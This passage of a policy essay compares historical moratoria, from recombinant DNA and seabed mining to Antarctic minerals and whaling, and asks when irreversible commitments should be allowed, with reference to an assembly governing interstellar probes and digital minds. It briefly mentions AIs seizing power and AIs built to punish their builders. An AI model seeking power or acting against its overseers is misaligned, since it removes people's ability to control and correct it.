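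Deadlines made surprisingly little difference. The recombinant DNA pause had no end date and finished in an orderly way, while the 60-day and 120-day limits both slipped. Having someone responsible for writing the next set of rules mattered more. The 1974 signatories named the NIH, which also controlled research funding, so researchers had a reason to follow its guidelines. The 2019 call left the last step to "broad societal consensus" within each country, but gave no one the job of seeking that consensus or the authority to certify it.

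The scientists who paused their research in 1974 and 2012 also badly wanted to resume it. This made them impatient for rules and probably led them to accept restrictions they would otherwise have fought. Most supporters of a ban on heritable editing lose nothing while it continues, so they have little reason to hurry. But impatience can also weaken the rules, as it may have when flu researchers spent their pause explaining the benefits of their own experiments.

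It also helps a moratorium if the forbidden act is narrow and comes in degrees. A laboratory could do a smaller, weaker or better contained version of most recombinant DNA experiments and learn from it. There is no equivalent for creating a gene-edited child. Interstellar probes are in between, since a company could fly one that cannot copy itself, but it could not partly launch a fleet.

Article 4 of the sample draft does fairly badly on this comparison. It has a strong enforcer, which most of these pauses lacked, but it assigns nobody to work out the terms on which launches might begin. An expiry clause would put some pressure on the assembly, but the American suspension of 2025 shows that officials can miss a deadline when the delay hurts other people rather than them.

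### The cases nobody remembers

All these comparisons rest on a small, nonrandom set of cases. People remember Asilomar because it worked and has been a model for scientists ever since, but they seldom commemorate calls for a pause that everyone ignored.

Time's *DOOMSDAY* notes that scientists had not tried such self-policing since 1939, when some physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. That attempt went badly at first because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results on nuclear fission anyway, and others soon followed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised a similar appeal, an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped.

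Suppose, hypothetically, that scientists have called for forty pauses and their colleagues observed ten. If historians remember nine of the ten successes but only three of the thirty failures, a drafter relying on the historical record would find nine successes in twelve cases, a rate of 75%, when the true rate is 25%.

Some successes are also missing from the record. Before anyone had written an open letter, Berg postponed his planned experiments with a tumour virus after a colleague, Robert Pollack, questioned their safety. Historians know about this only because Berg became famous. Other researchers have presumably dropped dangerous projects without telling anyone.

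The best-known moratorium, on recombinant DNA research, also ended unusually easily, because the technology turned out to be much safer than its inventors had feared. Nobody had to tell hundreds of ambitious scientists that the evidence was bad and that they could never resume. An assembly that permanently ruled out interstellar settlement because the evidence was bad would be asking for a kind of obedience that was not tested at Asilomar.

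## What moratoria between states show

A researcher who breaks a pause may lose a grant or a job, but governments have no funder or employer to answer to. Even so, they have tried several times to leave a place alone, or to delay an act with lasting effects, until they had agreed on rules. The closest precedent for Article 4 is the vote on banning mining of the deep seabed. Most of the countries that wanted the ban were unable to mine there, and it was opposed by most of those that hoped to.

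### The seabed moratorium of 1969

Lumps of rock called nodules lie on the deep seabed, mostly in the Pacific, and contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. By the late 1960s, companies in a few rich countries hoped to collect them. Poorer countries feared that mining would start before anyone had decided who owned the nodules. In December 1969, the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that until an international regime existed, states and persons were "bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" beyond national jurisdiction. It added that nobody should recognise a claim to any part of the area.

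Two weeks earlier, the resolution had passed in committee by 52 votes to 27, with 35 abstentions, according to press releases that the law firm Nossaman, Waters, Scott, Krueger & Riordan (1969) sent to colleagues. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Japan all voted against it. The United States warned that in the full assembly it would treat the matter as an important question, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The committee vote would have fallen just short of that threshold, but the final vote of 62 to 28 exceeded it by two votes.

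Several opponents complained that nobody had agreed where national jurisdiction ended, so a country could evade the ban by claiming more of the seabed. The American delegate, Christopher Phillips, predicted "a race to grab and hold the seabed". Even Malta, which had brought the subject to the UN two years before, voted no because it thought the ban would penalise countries that had not yet claimed anything.

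Coastal states did extend their rights to 200 nautical miles over the next decade or so. But Chile and Peru had already made such claims in 1947, and fish and oil were worth far more than nodules, so the moratorium probably did little to cause the extensions. The complaint about boundaries is still useful to a drafter, because Article 4 forbids launches "towards another star", and a company could say that its craft was bound for the edge of the solar system and then let it keep going.

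Phillips preferred to let mining go ahead, provided that it did not affect where the boundary eventually ran and that the later regime protected investments miners had already made. This is less neutral than it sounds, because the countries writing the regime would have to protect whatever the first miners had invested.

Murphy (1979) raised a simpler, legal objection in *The Politics of Manganese Nodules*, arguing that a General Assembly resolution is not binding by itself and that the United States had never agreed to this one. Murphy was the leading advocate in Congress of licensing American seabed miners, so he was not impartial, but few international lawyers would dispute his general point about resolutions. He also reported that by late 1978 developing countries rarely mentioned the moratorium.

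He also said openly that industrial countries had opposed it because they might have had to choose between a regime they disliked and never mining at all. As in the bargaining over star systems, if nobody gets anything until there is a deal, the party most eager to start has to concede the most. Developing countries feared that mining would begin before they had secured the regime they wanted.

The UN General Assembly (1970) declared the deep seabed and its resources the "common heritage of mankind", a phrase both sides could vote for. No state voted against the declaration. But the U.S. Department of State's *Airgram CA-1381 From the Department of State*, sent in March 1970, had instructed American delegates to accept the phrase as a concept without legal force and to maintain that existing law applied until states agreed on new rules. In the American view, existing law included the freedom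 to mine.

### Licences while everyone waited

The U.S. *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980) was also meant to apply only until an international regime existed, but it is still in force 46 years later. The General Assembly had forbidden mining until there was such a regime, whereas Congress permitted it under licence, with no commercial mining before 1988. Congress disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed and made each licence exclusive only against Americans and citizens of countries with matching laws. The United States thus rejected the ban on mining but came fairly close to accepting the ban on claims.

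Diplomats finished the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. The United States, Britain and Germany rejected it mainly because of its mining rules, according to the International Seabed Authority (2022), which the convention created to control mining in the international area. A 1994 agreement changed those rules to meet the industrial countries' objections, and Britain and Germany then joined. Murphy had predicted that American licensing would spur the negotiators on, and perhaps it did, but the United States has never joined the treaty.

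The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has not authorised any mining, because its members are still negotiating a mining code. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the members two years to finish the code, and they missed the deadline. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) predicts that the talks will continue into 2027. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), 46 countries have called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause. They include Britain, which voted against the 1969 moratorium.

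In March 2025, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that it would seek permission to mine under the 1980 law. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. On April 24, President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, including for international waters. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* argues that a country that rejected the convention's mining rules and insisted on its older freedom to mine keeps that freedom.

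The US ocean agency, NOAA (2026), ruled in May 2026 that The Metals Company was eligible for one exploration licence, but did not yet issue it. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported on November 9 that the company expected a decision by mid-December on its application for a licence and a commercial mining permit. The exploration leases described in Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) cover American federal waters, so they don't affect the international area.

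Greenpeace complained at the Authority's July meeting that the company's subsidiaries had gathered data under contracts with the Authority and that the American applications then relied on those data. If that is right, the Authority's contracts helped to equip a company that may now bypass the Authority. An assembly that licensed a scout probe would run the same risk, because the probe's builders could use what they learned to prepare a fleet.

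Nobody has mined the international seabed commercially in the 57 years since the resolution, but that is weak evidence that the moratorium worked. If mining would have been profitable in only three of those years, the ban was tested only three times.

Legal uncertainty may have restrained miners more than the ban did. Congress complained in 1980 that this uncertainty was likely to discourage investors. In July 2026, the head of the Authority's technical commission reported that many contractors were spending much less than planned and blamed the lack of mining rules. A lack of rules can therefore slow a first mover that needs investors, buyers and courts to accept its title, but it won't slow a company that only wants to spread its values through the galaxy and has the money to do so.

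In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, Ternier suggests the seabed system as a model for mining the Moon and asteroids. She prefers it to tradable national mining rights, which could strengthen national claims. Unlike Article 4, the seabed system gives one body the job of writing rules. But that body hasn't finished them after three decades of work, and a powerful country can still stay outside the system.

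### Antarctica and the freezing of claims

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. In December 1959, these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty.

Article IV of the treaty froze the dispute without requiring any state to give up an existing claim or recognise anyone else's. While the treaty lasts, no member may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim. In 1978, for example, Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where she had the first baby born on the continent. Without Article IV, Argentina could have cited the birth as evidence of settlement to support its claim.

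If no rule covers the matter, a party can build first and later argue that its long, unchallenged presence gives it a claim. A freeze rules out that argument in advance but, unlike a ban, leaves everyone free to build. In Hohfeld's terms, members keep the liberty to put up a station but have no power to gain territory by doing so.

A drafter could add a similar clause to the sample draft: "Nothing anyone does before the assembly votes creates, strengthens or weakens a claim." This would work fairly well for a mine on the Moon, whose owners want people on Earth to respect their title. It would do little about probes forty light-years away, because the company could hold the asteroids there without any title. Nor would it help delegates who wanted the asteroids left whole. The equivalent for new minds would be a rule that creating them before the vote gives nobody extra votes. That would remove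 one reason to mass-produce them, but any already created would still exist and need somewhere to live.

The Antarctic Treaty did not cover minerals. In 1977 its voting members urged everyone to refrain from exploration and mining while they worked on rules. The request resembled the seabed moratorium, but it came from the countries best placed to mine. In 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but it could not take effect unless all seven countries with territorial claims in Antarctica ratified it.

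Early in 1989 an Argentine supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled a great deal of oil in Alaska. Australia and France refused to ratify the convention later that year. In 1991 the members signed a protocol in Madrid that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The pause was supposed to end in mining rules but ended in a ban, partly because nobody was mining there yet.

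The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. The voting members can already change it if they all agree. From 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any of them can call a review conference, which could adopt a change by a majority. Even then, all 26 countries that had voting rights in 1991 would have to ratify the change, and the ban would stay until a binding system for regulating mining was in force. If a change has been adopted but hasn't taken effect within three years, any member may leave with two years' notice.

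### Nuclear tests, whales and geoengineering

By early November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty, though they had signed no agreement to stop. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

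The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb on September 1. It tested dozens more that autumn, including the most powerful weapon ever detonated. Engineers can't arrange a series like that in a few days, so they must have prepared while the moratorium was still in force. Article 4 has the same gap because it forbids launching but not building. A company could finish its fleet during the deliberation and launch it as soon as the framework faltered.

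In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, setting catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The motion passed 25 to 7, one vote more than the three-quarters majority it needed. The commission also promised to assess the effects by 1990 and to consider new limits.

The International Whaling Commission's scientists devised a cautious method for calculating safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994 but never used to set commercial limits. Members could not agree on how to supervise whalers, and many had come to think that nobody should hunt whales commercially, however many there were. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. The moratorium worked well for people who wanted more whales, but those who had accepted it as a temporary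 measure got the scientific work they had been promised without any new catch limits.

Members of the UN's biodiversity convention have taken a softer approach to geoengineering, or deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate. In 2008 they asked governments to prevent most experiments that fertilise the ocean so that it absorbs more carbon. In 2010 they extended the request to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and people had properly considered the risks. They exempted small, controlled studies.

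The 2010 decision isn't legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. In 2012 a company backed by a Haida village put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off Canada, which is a member. A decade later an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. These interventions were tiny, so they mostly show that nobody was checking. No government determined to cool the planet has yet tested the decision.

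### Whether a ban on probes or new minds would hold

Restraint is easier when only a few parties are capable of the act. In 1958, three governments were able to stop all nuclear tests within weeks, but the pause no longer covered every nuclear power 15 months later, when France became the fourth. By this measure, a ban on fast interstellar probes would be relatively easy to maintain for as long as launching a fleet takes the energy of a Dyson swarm. A ban on creating new minds would be harder to maintain because computers are everywhere, and if one developer's software leaked, anyone with enough computers could run copies.

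The Antarctic ban also cost its members little, because nobody had found a deposit worth mining there. The seabed system came under much more pressure once a powerful government decided that it needed the metals. Interstellar probes would earn nothing for years, which should put off ordinary investors but not a group that wants to own the galaxy. Conscious AI could be far more tempting, because if systems that do paid work turn out to have experiences, a ban would take away income that companies already depend on.

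Detecting violations may matter even more. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. In whaling, the Soviet Union reported its own fleet's catches, and it concealed roughly 180,000 whales between the late 1940s and the 1970s.

An enforcer could easily see the swarm and launcher that a fleet of fast probes would need. A single slow probe would be much easier to hide, but a faster craft could catch it if somebody noticed it soon enough. Inspectors at a data centre would have a harder task, because they could count the computers and still not know whether any of the programs felt anything. A ban on minds would therefore have to be based on something measurable, such as computing power or design features, and would cover many systems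 that feel nothing.

The whaling commission had a date and a scientific task for reviewing its ban, but this helped less than supporters might have hoped because members still disagreed about the ban's purpose. The Madrid rules are more carefully written because they specify that if a review fails, mining remains illegal and a frustrated member can eventually leave. A review of a ban on creating new minds could work similarly, provided somebody decided beforehand whether any minds created illegally could vote in it.

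A ban on probes could not safely copy the Madrid protocol's exit provision. A country that left the protocol would have to give two years' notice and then build a mine, and the others could use that time to bargain with it or put pressure on it. Even after the mine opened, they might persuade it to stop. A company with a finished fleet would need only a few minutes outside the framework to launch it.

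## Deciding when an irreversible commitment should be allowed

Drafters who give nobody a way out of the ban on probes have made an irreversible commitment themselves, so they can't object to an act just because it is permanent. They need to decide which permanent acts help the deliberation or are good enough to go ahead without waiting for it. They also need grounds for refusing the many people who will claim to have found another such act.

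### Binding oneself

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding, in which people give up an option because they expect to choose badly later. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes a much older comparison with politics by Spinoza, who thought kings followed Ulysses's example when they told their judges to disregard any royal command that broke established law.

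But a society is not one person. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, points out that Ulysses was already the captain of an obedient crew, whereas a crowd has no will to bind until it has some rule for reaching decisions. Elster himself came to doubt the comparison, quoting the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that in politics people try to bind only others, never themselves.

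Holmes had already offered a better defence of constitutions in a 1988 essay. As Kis explains it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), people can't decide anything while the decision procedure itself is open to challenge, so fixing the procedure lets later generations make decisions they otherwise couldn't. If 91 of the 180 delegates could suspend the two-thirds rule whenever it blocked them, they could license the probes one day, and a different 91 could revoke the licence the next.

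Rules that protect speech, votes and dissent work similarly. Suppose the assembly could adopt any of ten constitutions, one of which abolishes elections and jails critics. If it adopts that one, it can never reach the other nine. A permanent rule against it closes one outcome in ten. Without the rule, if the assembly has a probability p of adopting it, it loses 0.9p of the outcomes on average, so the rule keeps more options open whenever p is above about 11%.

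Kis sets out three objections by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to self-binding by constitution. The first is that a compulsory delay would be enough to deal with a brief panic. The second is that when citizens disagree in good faith, nobody can assume that the earlier majority was thinking clearly and the later one is not. The third is that judges who interpret a phrase like "equal protection" use their own judgement, unlike a crew with exact orders. Kis accepts these points but replies that one procedure can be more likely than another to produce correct decisions, even if everybody is rational. That reply is a good defence of a rule protecting critics, who help people discover mistakes, but it would not justify a permanent ban on settlement.

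Even a rule about procedure can settle too much. "One vote for each human adult, for ever" would stop a company from controlling elections with the votes of billions of copied minds, but it would also bar all digital minds from ever voting. Drafters could instead permanently forbid the abolition of elections and leave the definition of a voter open to amendment.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill expects that without intervention, the ideologies that built the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their rivals would win. This creates the lock-in paradox, that preventing lock-in may itself require some lock-in. *AGI and lock-in* similarly treats very stable institutions as a possible existential risk, but also as something liberal democracy may need in order to survive. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have done this successfully,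 if their constitution's values end up shaping the world after superintelligence.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that values can be made permanent so easily. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change, and software decays even though anyone can copy it. If he is right, a tyranny would be less permanent than MacAskill fears, but a guarantee of free speech would be less permanent too.

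The enforcer's task matters more here than how long the rule lasts. A rule against punishing critics mainly requires the enforcer to leave people alone. MacAskill also mentions international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Whoever enforced those rules would need power over births or borders, and could use it for other purposes. A drafter who appeals to the paradox should have to show that the protective lock-in requires less power than the lock-in it prevents.

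### Ending a harm for good

Smallpox was still killing around two million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation's governing assembly declared smallpox eradicated three years later. The virus had no animal host, so it could not return by itself. The campaign removed the possibility that smallpox would keep spreading, and hardly any moral view gives people a reason to regret losing that possibility.

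The dispute over the last stocks of the virus is harder. Two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, officially hold them. The organisation planned to destroy them by the end of 1993, but postponed the date several times and has had no fixed date since 2002. Those who want to destroy the virus fear an accident or theft. In 1978 it killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham. An escape could do more damage now because routine vaccination has stopped and most people have no immunity. Those who want to keep the stocks say that researchers need live virus to test drugs and vaccines, in case somebody has a hidden supply. The forgotten vials at the NIH in 2014 showed that this was possible.

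A laboratory could probably recreate smallpox even if the remaining stocks were destroyed. Scientists published the virus's genome in the 1990s, and by 2017 a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA it ordered by mail. Destroying the stocks would therefore neither rule out future research nor guarantee safety. Keeping them frozen leaves the choice open unless the virus escapes.

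### Agreeing before anyone has won

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements about the future, like insurance against lightning, can be made only before the outcome is known. Its main example is a race in which either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner will control 10,000 and the loser 1. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

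Suppose one side has a 20% chance of winning. The race would give it about 2,000 units on average, the same as a guaranteed 20% share. But it would value the race no more than a certain 10^(4 × 0.2), or about 6 units, so the guarantee is far better. The other side, with an 80% chance, values the race at about 1,600 units and would much rather have the remaining 8,000 for certain. The room for a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer:

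| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | Nothing |

A side that just wants as many resources as possible gains nothing from this insurance, because 2,000 units are worth no more to it than a 20% chance of 10,000. Enforcement is also difficult, since whoever pulls ahead could break the agreement. Forethought suggests the two sides could grow in step, install AIs that would punish their own builders for cheating, or jointly build a force to uphold the deal. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something like this would work, though political leaders may find such methods too strange to trust.

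The paper's main concern is that people would decide before they were wise enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and many people struggling with inflation sold theirs for very little. *Carving up the future* similarly warns that groups in power may quickly negotiate terms for the long-term future based on poor knowledge and outdated moral ideas. Forethought would consider capping the share of their future resources that people can commit, perhaps at 10%, and letting a court or an AI cancel deals that were foolish given what the parties knew.

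A cap would not help people outside the deal. Two powers that split the reachable universe equally would leave nothing for other countries or later generations. But they don't need to divide all of it. With odds of 80 to 20, even the stronger side would prefer a guaranteed 2,000 units to the race, so a framework could promise each power 20% and leave the other 60% to the assembly. The stronger side would stop preferring this offer once its chance of winning passed about 83%, so the drafters would have to finish before then.

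A temporary agreement would only partly substitute for a permanent one. If the two sides had to renegotiate after twenty years, one might by then be strong enough to dictate terms, and both might race to gain that advantage beforehand.

### Chances that close

Skran (2024), in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, argues for hurrying because nobody knows how long humanity will remain able to settle space. Humanity will die out regardless if that period is very short and survive regardless if it is very long, but if it is somewhere in between, humanity will survive only by pushing hard. Hurrying therefore seems never to do harm.

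The argument for hurrying leaves out the possibility that there is plenty of time and a hasty settlement makes a terrible arrangement permanent. Once that possibility is considered, waiting can be the better choice. If it is ignored, the same reasoning would justify rushing almost anything that might one day become impossible.

Some opportunities are temporary, but people can often take them without making an irreversible commitment. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that any new space treaty or law could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, a clause that later governments could still repeal. He thinks it would meet little resistance now. By the time most people realise that large-scale settlement is coming, there may be only a few years left, and companies with launchers would have a reason to oppose the clause.

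### Settlement as insurance

In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb (2019) begins his case for settling Mars with a thought experiment. Archaeologists find a pyramid near Giza containing a vial that offers the best hope of curing cancer, but they can reach the vial only by destroying the pyramid. Gottlieb thinks they should destroy it. Saving the human species matters even more than curing cancer, so in his view it would also justify damaging Mars as an object of scientific study. He also argues against waiting for a specific threat, just as nobody waits until they are dying to buy health insurance. People who began settling Mars only after spotting a killer asteroid might not have time to finish.

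The philosopher Ian Stoner objects that settlers would take war and environmental destruction with them to Mars. He adds that even an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would probably not kill every human, because people have simple protections, such as blankets, that the dinosaurs lacked. Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars. He admits that a full case for an obligation to settle Mars would have to compare settlement with other ways of protecting humanity, such as reducing nuclear arsenals.

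A settlement is useful as insurance only if it can survive when the supply ships stop. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue in *A City on Mars* that an independent Martian economy is far beyond present means. Skran disputes much of their book but concedes that a self-supporting civilisation in space will take centuries. Unlike them, he concludes that work should start immediately because it will take so long.

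Suppose self-sufficiency takes 200 years, and each year brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth. The chance that the disaster comes before the settlement can survive alone is then 18%, or 19% if the settlement starts ten years later. So delay still adds some risk despite the Weinersmiths' point, though better technology might make up some of the lost decade. Their point means that a few years of deliberation would add little risk, and that the first steps can be modest, such as a supply base on dry Martian ground that the assembly could still move.

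### The case against binding the living

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, dated September 6, Jefferson wrote that he thought one generation had no right to bind another. He calculated from life expectancy tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law should expire by then. He called enforcing a law any longer "an act of force", in a passage that Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025) reprints.

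According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison answered that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living owe something for the benefits they inherit. Expiry could also be dangerous. If Article 1, the ban on attacks, lapsed every nineteen years, each country would have a reason to arm in the eighteenth year in case the others did not renew it.

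Jefferson's calculation gives odd results for the populations a framework might govern. At the very low death rate Bostrom assumes after a successful superintelligence, half the adults would still be alive after nearly a thousand years. In a population of digital minds that doubled every month, half would be newcomers after one month.

In *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that changing the law is a central democratic activity, because people make mistakes and need to correct them, and that unamendable laws have often served strategic and unjust purposes. The United States Constitution forbade any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people before 1808. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery in the states, but too few states ratified the amendment.

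Defenders of entrenchment can point to Germany's post-war constitution, which puts human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment. Schwartzberg's objection is weakest against rules like these, since a majority that abolished democracy would also end the power to change laws. It is much stronger against permanent answers to disputed questions. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) makes a related complaint about *What We Owe the Future*, accusing MacAskill and his movement of presuming to legislate for humanity without its consent, a charge that could also be made against anyone who asks for a permanent exception.

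### Tests for an exception

An official could require an irreversible commitment to pass four tests, but a determined faction could try to cheat on each.

- *People with rival moral views support it.* A faction could split into ten groups that all agree and present them as ten traditions, or dismiss its critics as unreasonable. The assembly should therefore list the views it will consult before anybody applies, and let their own adherents choose who speaks for them.
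- *Its object is narrow.* A short request can have enormous effects, as "one small probe" does if the probe copies itself. The official should judge everything the act would set in motion, together with the applicant's earlier exceptions.
- *The deadline is real.* A faction could start a race and then plead that it has no time left. A deadline should not count if the applicant created it or could postpone it, or if the enforcer could remove it by stopping a rival.
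- *No reversible substitute would do.* An applicant could define its goal so precisely that only its own plan achieves it, or starve the alternatives of money. Opponents should have a chance to propose a substitute, with public funds to investigate it.

Opponents could cheat too, by suggesting one imaginary substitute after another until the deadline passed, so a substitute should count only if somebody could have it ready in time. A small group could also withhold its support until the applicant paid it, so the official should look for broad support across the listed views and not give each one a veto.

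The campaign to eradicate smallpox would have passed these tests. Almost everybody shared its narrow purpose, each year of delay meant many more deaths, and controlling the disease without eradicating it would have required vaccination forever. Destroying the remaining virus stocks is harder to justify, because governments disagree about it and can keep the virus frozen while they debate.

### One launch and one grant of rights

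Suppose the company asks to send a single probe to Alpha Centauri two years before the assembly votes on settlement. The probe would carry a replicator and a library of human genomes and culture, so that machines could rebuild civilisation if a disaster destroyed it here. People who worry about extinction might support this, but preservers and people who fear spreading suffering to other stars would object. The probe isn't a narrow commitment, because the replicator could spread across the galaxy. If the risk of such a disaster is one in a thousand a year, the chance of one before the vote is about 0.2%. A library on the Moon, without a replicator, would survive most catastrophes on Earth, and the assembly could remove it later. The official should therefore refuse the probe and approve the lunar library.

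The answer could change if astronomers found that something would sterilise the whole solar system in ten years. The deadline would then be real, a library on the Moon would be useless, and many preservers might change their minds. The official would still have to insist on a replicator that stopped after building one settlement.

Suppose somebody proposes a permanent charter that would give digital minds the vote and forbid anyone to delete them without storing a complete copy. MacAskill counts AI rights among the questions people are not yet wise enough to settle, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* records his preference for temporary commitments on AI rights. He thinks welfare rights could make AIs less inclined to seize power, but that too many rights too early could make them harder to control. He also expects companies to train their AIs not to ask for rights, so the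 official could infer very little from the AIs' silence.

Giving digital minds the vote fails the tests. People disagree deeply about it, and its effects would be enormous, since digital minds could block any repeal once they held more than a third of the votes. Giving them a representative in the assembly instead would be reversible.

The promise to store copies does better. People who think the systems feel nothing would lose only the small cost of storage. Operators could still switch off a dangerous system, so the promise would not prevent human control. A temporary promise would not be an adequate substitute, because a mind deleted after the promise expired would be gone for good. The promise must be made before the first planned deletion. It should cover only minds that already existed on a set date before the proposal was announced, because otherwise a company could create a billion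 more overnight and leave the public to store them forever.

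## Drafting a rule between silence and an open-ended ban

A promise to store copies of digital minds could last forever without much loss to almost anyone, but few rules about first moves are like that. For most of them, drafters will want a clause somewhere between silence and a permanent ban. They can choose from many such clauses. Each tends to fail in a predictable way, so an official who knows what to look for might notice the problem before an irreversible move, such as a fleet's departure.

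### Permission without title

The mildest clause lets anyone launch but declares in advance that nobody gains ownership by arriving first. Like the Antarctic freeze on claims, it would leave people free to explore, but it would do little about distant probes, whose owners don't need legal title. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests a stricter approach, an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty makes "seizers keepers" illegal.

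Title may not matter much near home either. *On owning galaxies* doubts that property rights will survive superintelligence and attributes the belief that they will to a "huge lack of imagination". If that is right, withholding title will have no effect, because whoever is physically there will have control. The first warning would probably be banks accepting unowned asteroids as security for loans, which would show that they had concluded possession will be enough.

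### Expiry and renewal

A ban with an expiry date might forbid launches until 2060 and permit them afterwards. People who want to settle space would know how long they had to wait, and the deliberation could not continue indefinitely by default. But everyone could prepare to launch as soon as the ban expired. If several companies had finished fleets by 2059, the ban would only have postponed the race. An inspector should therefore worry if many launchers are due for completion just before the deadline.

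Long bans may also collapse before they expire. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its makers call a recommendation, not a prediction, has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains why the plan doesn't rely on a much longer delay. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement that achieved nothing for fifty years would probably collapse too, so the parties should aim to finish their work within a decade or two.

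In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill mentions a deadline measured in computation instead of years. This makes sense if AI does most of the deliberating. But suppose the limit is twenty years' worth of computing at the initial rate, and the rate doubles every year. The total would reach 15 years' worth after four years and 31 after five, so the ban would end during the fifth year. Anyone with enough computers could also end the ban sooner by running useless computations.

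A reauthorisation clause ends the ban on a set date unless the assembly votes to renew it. The result can depend entirely on whether lifting the ban or renewing it requires a large majority. Suppose 99 of the 180 delegates want to allow launches and the other 81 want to keep the ban. If lifting the ban takes two-thirds, or 120 votes, the ban stays. If renewing it takes two-thirds, the ban lapses. The two rules give opposite results whenever between 61 and 119 delegates favour launches.

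A threshold that changes over time would make the default less decisive. Renewal could require 61 votes after ten years, 91 after twenty and 120 after thirty. The 81 delegates would then win the first vote but lose the second, unless they had persuaded ten more by then.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, had a sliding threshold too. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but for fourteen kinds of decision it also needed 12.5% from other members. The interim agreement of 1964, reproduced in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lowered this to 8.5% for some of these decisions if the members were still deadlocked after sixty days.

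Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's interim agreement as a trade in which the United States got favourable terms quickly in return for a promise to renegotiate them later. The United States had the technology and wanted an early victory over the Soviet Union in space. The governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969, and did so in December 1968. Negotiations lasted until 1971, and the new agreements, which capped the American share of the votes at 40%, came into force in February 1973, three years later than planned.

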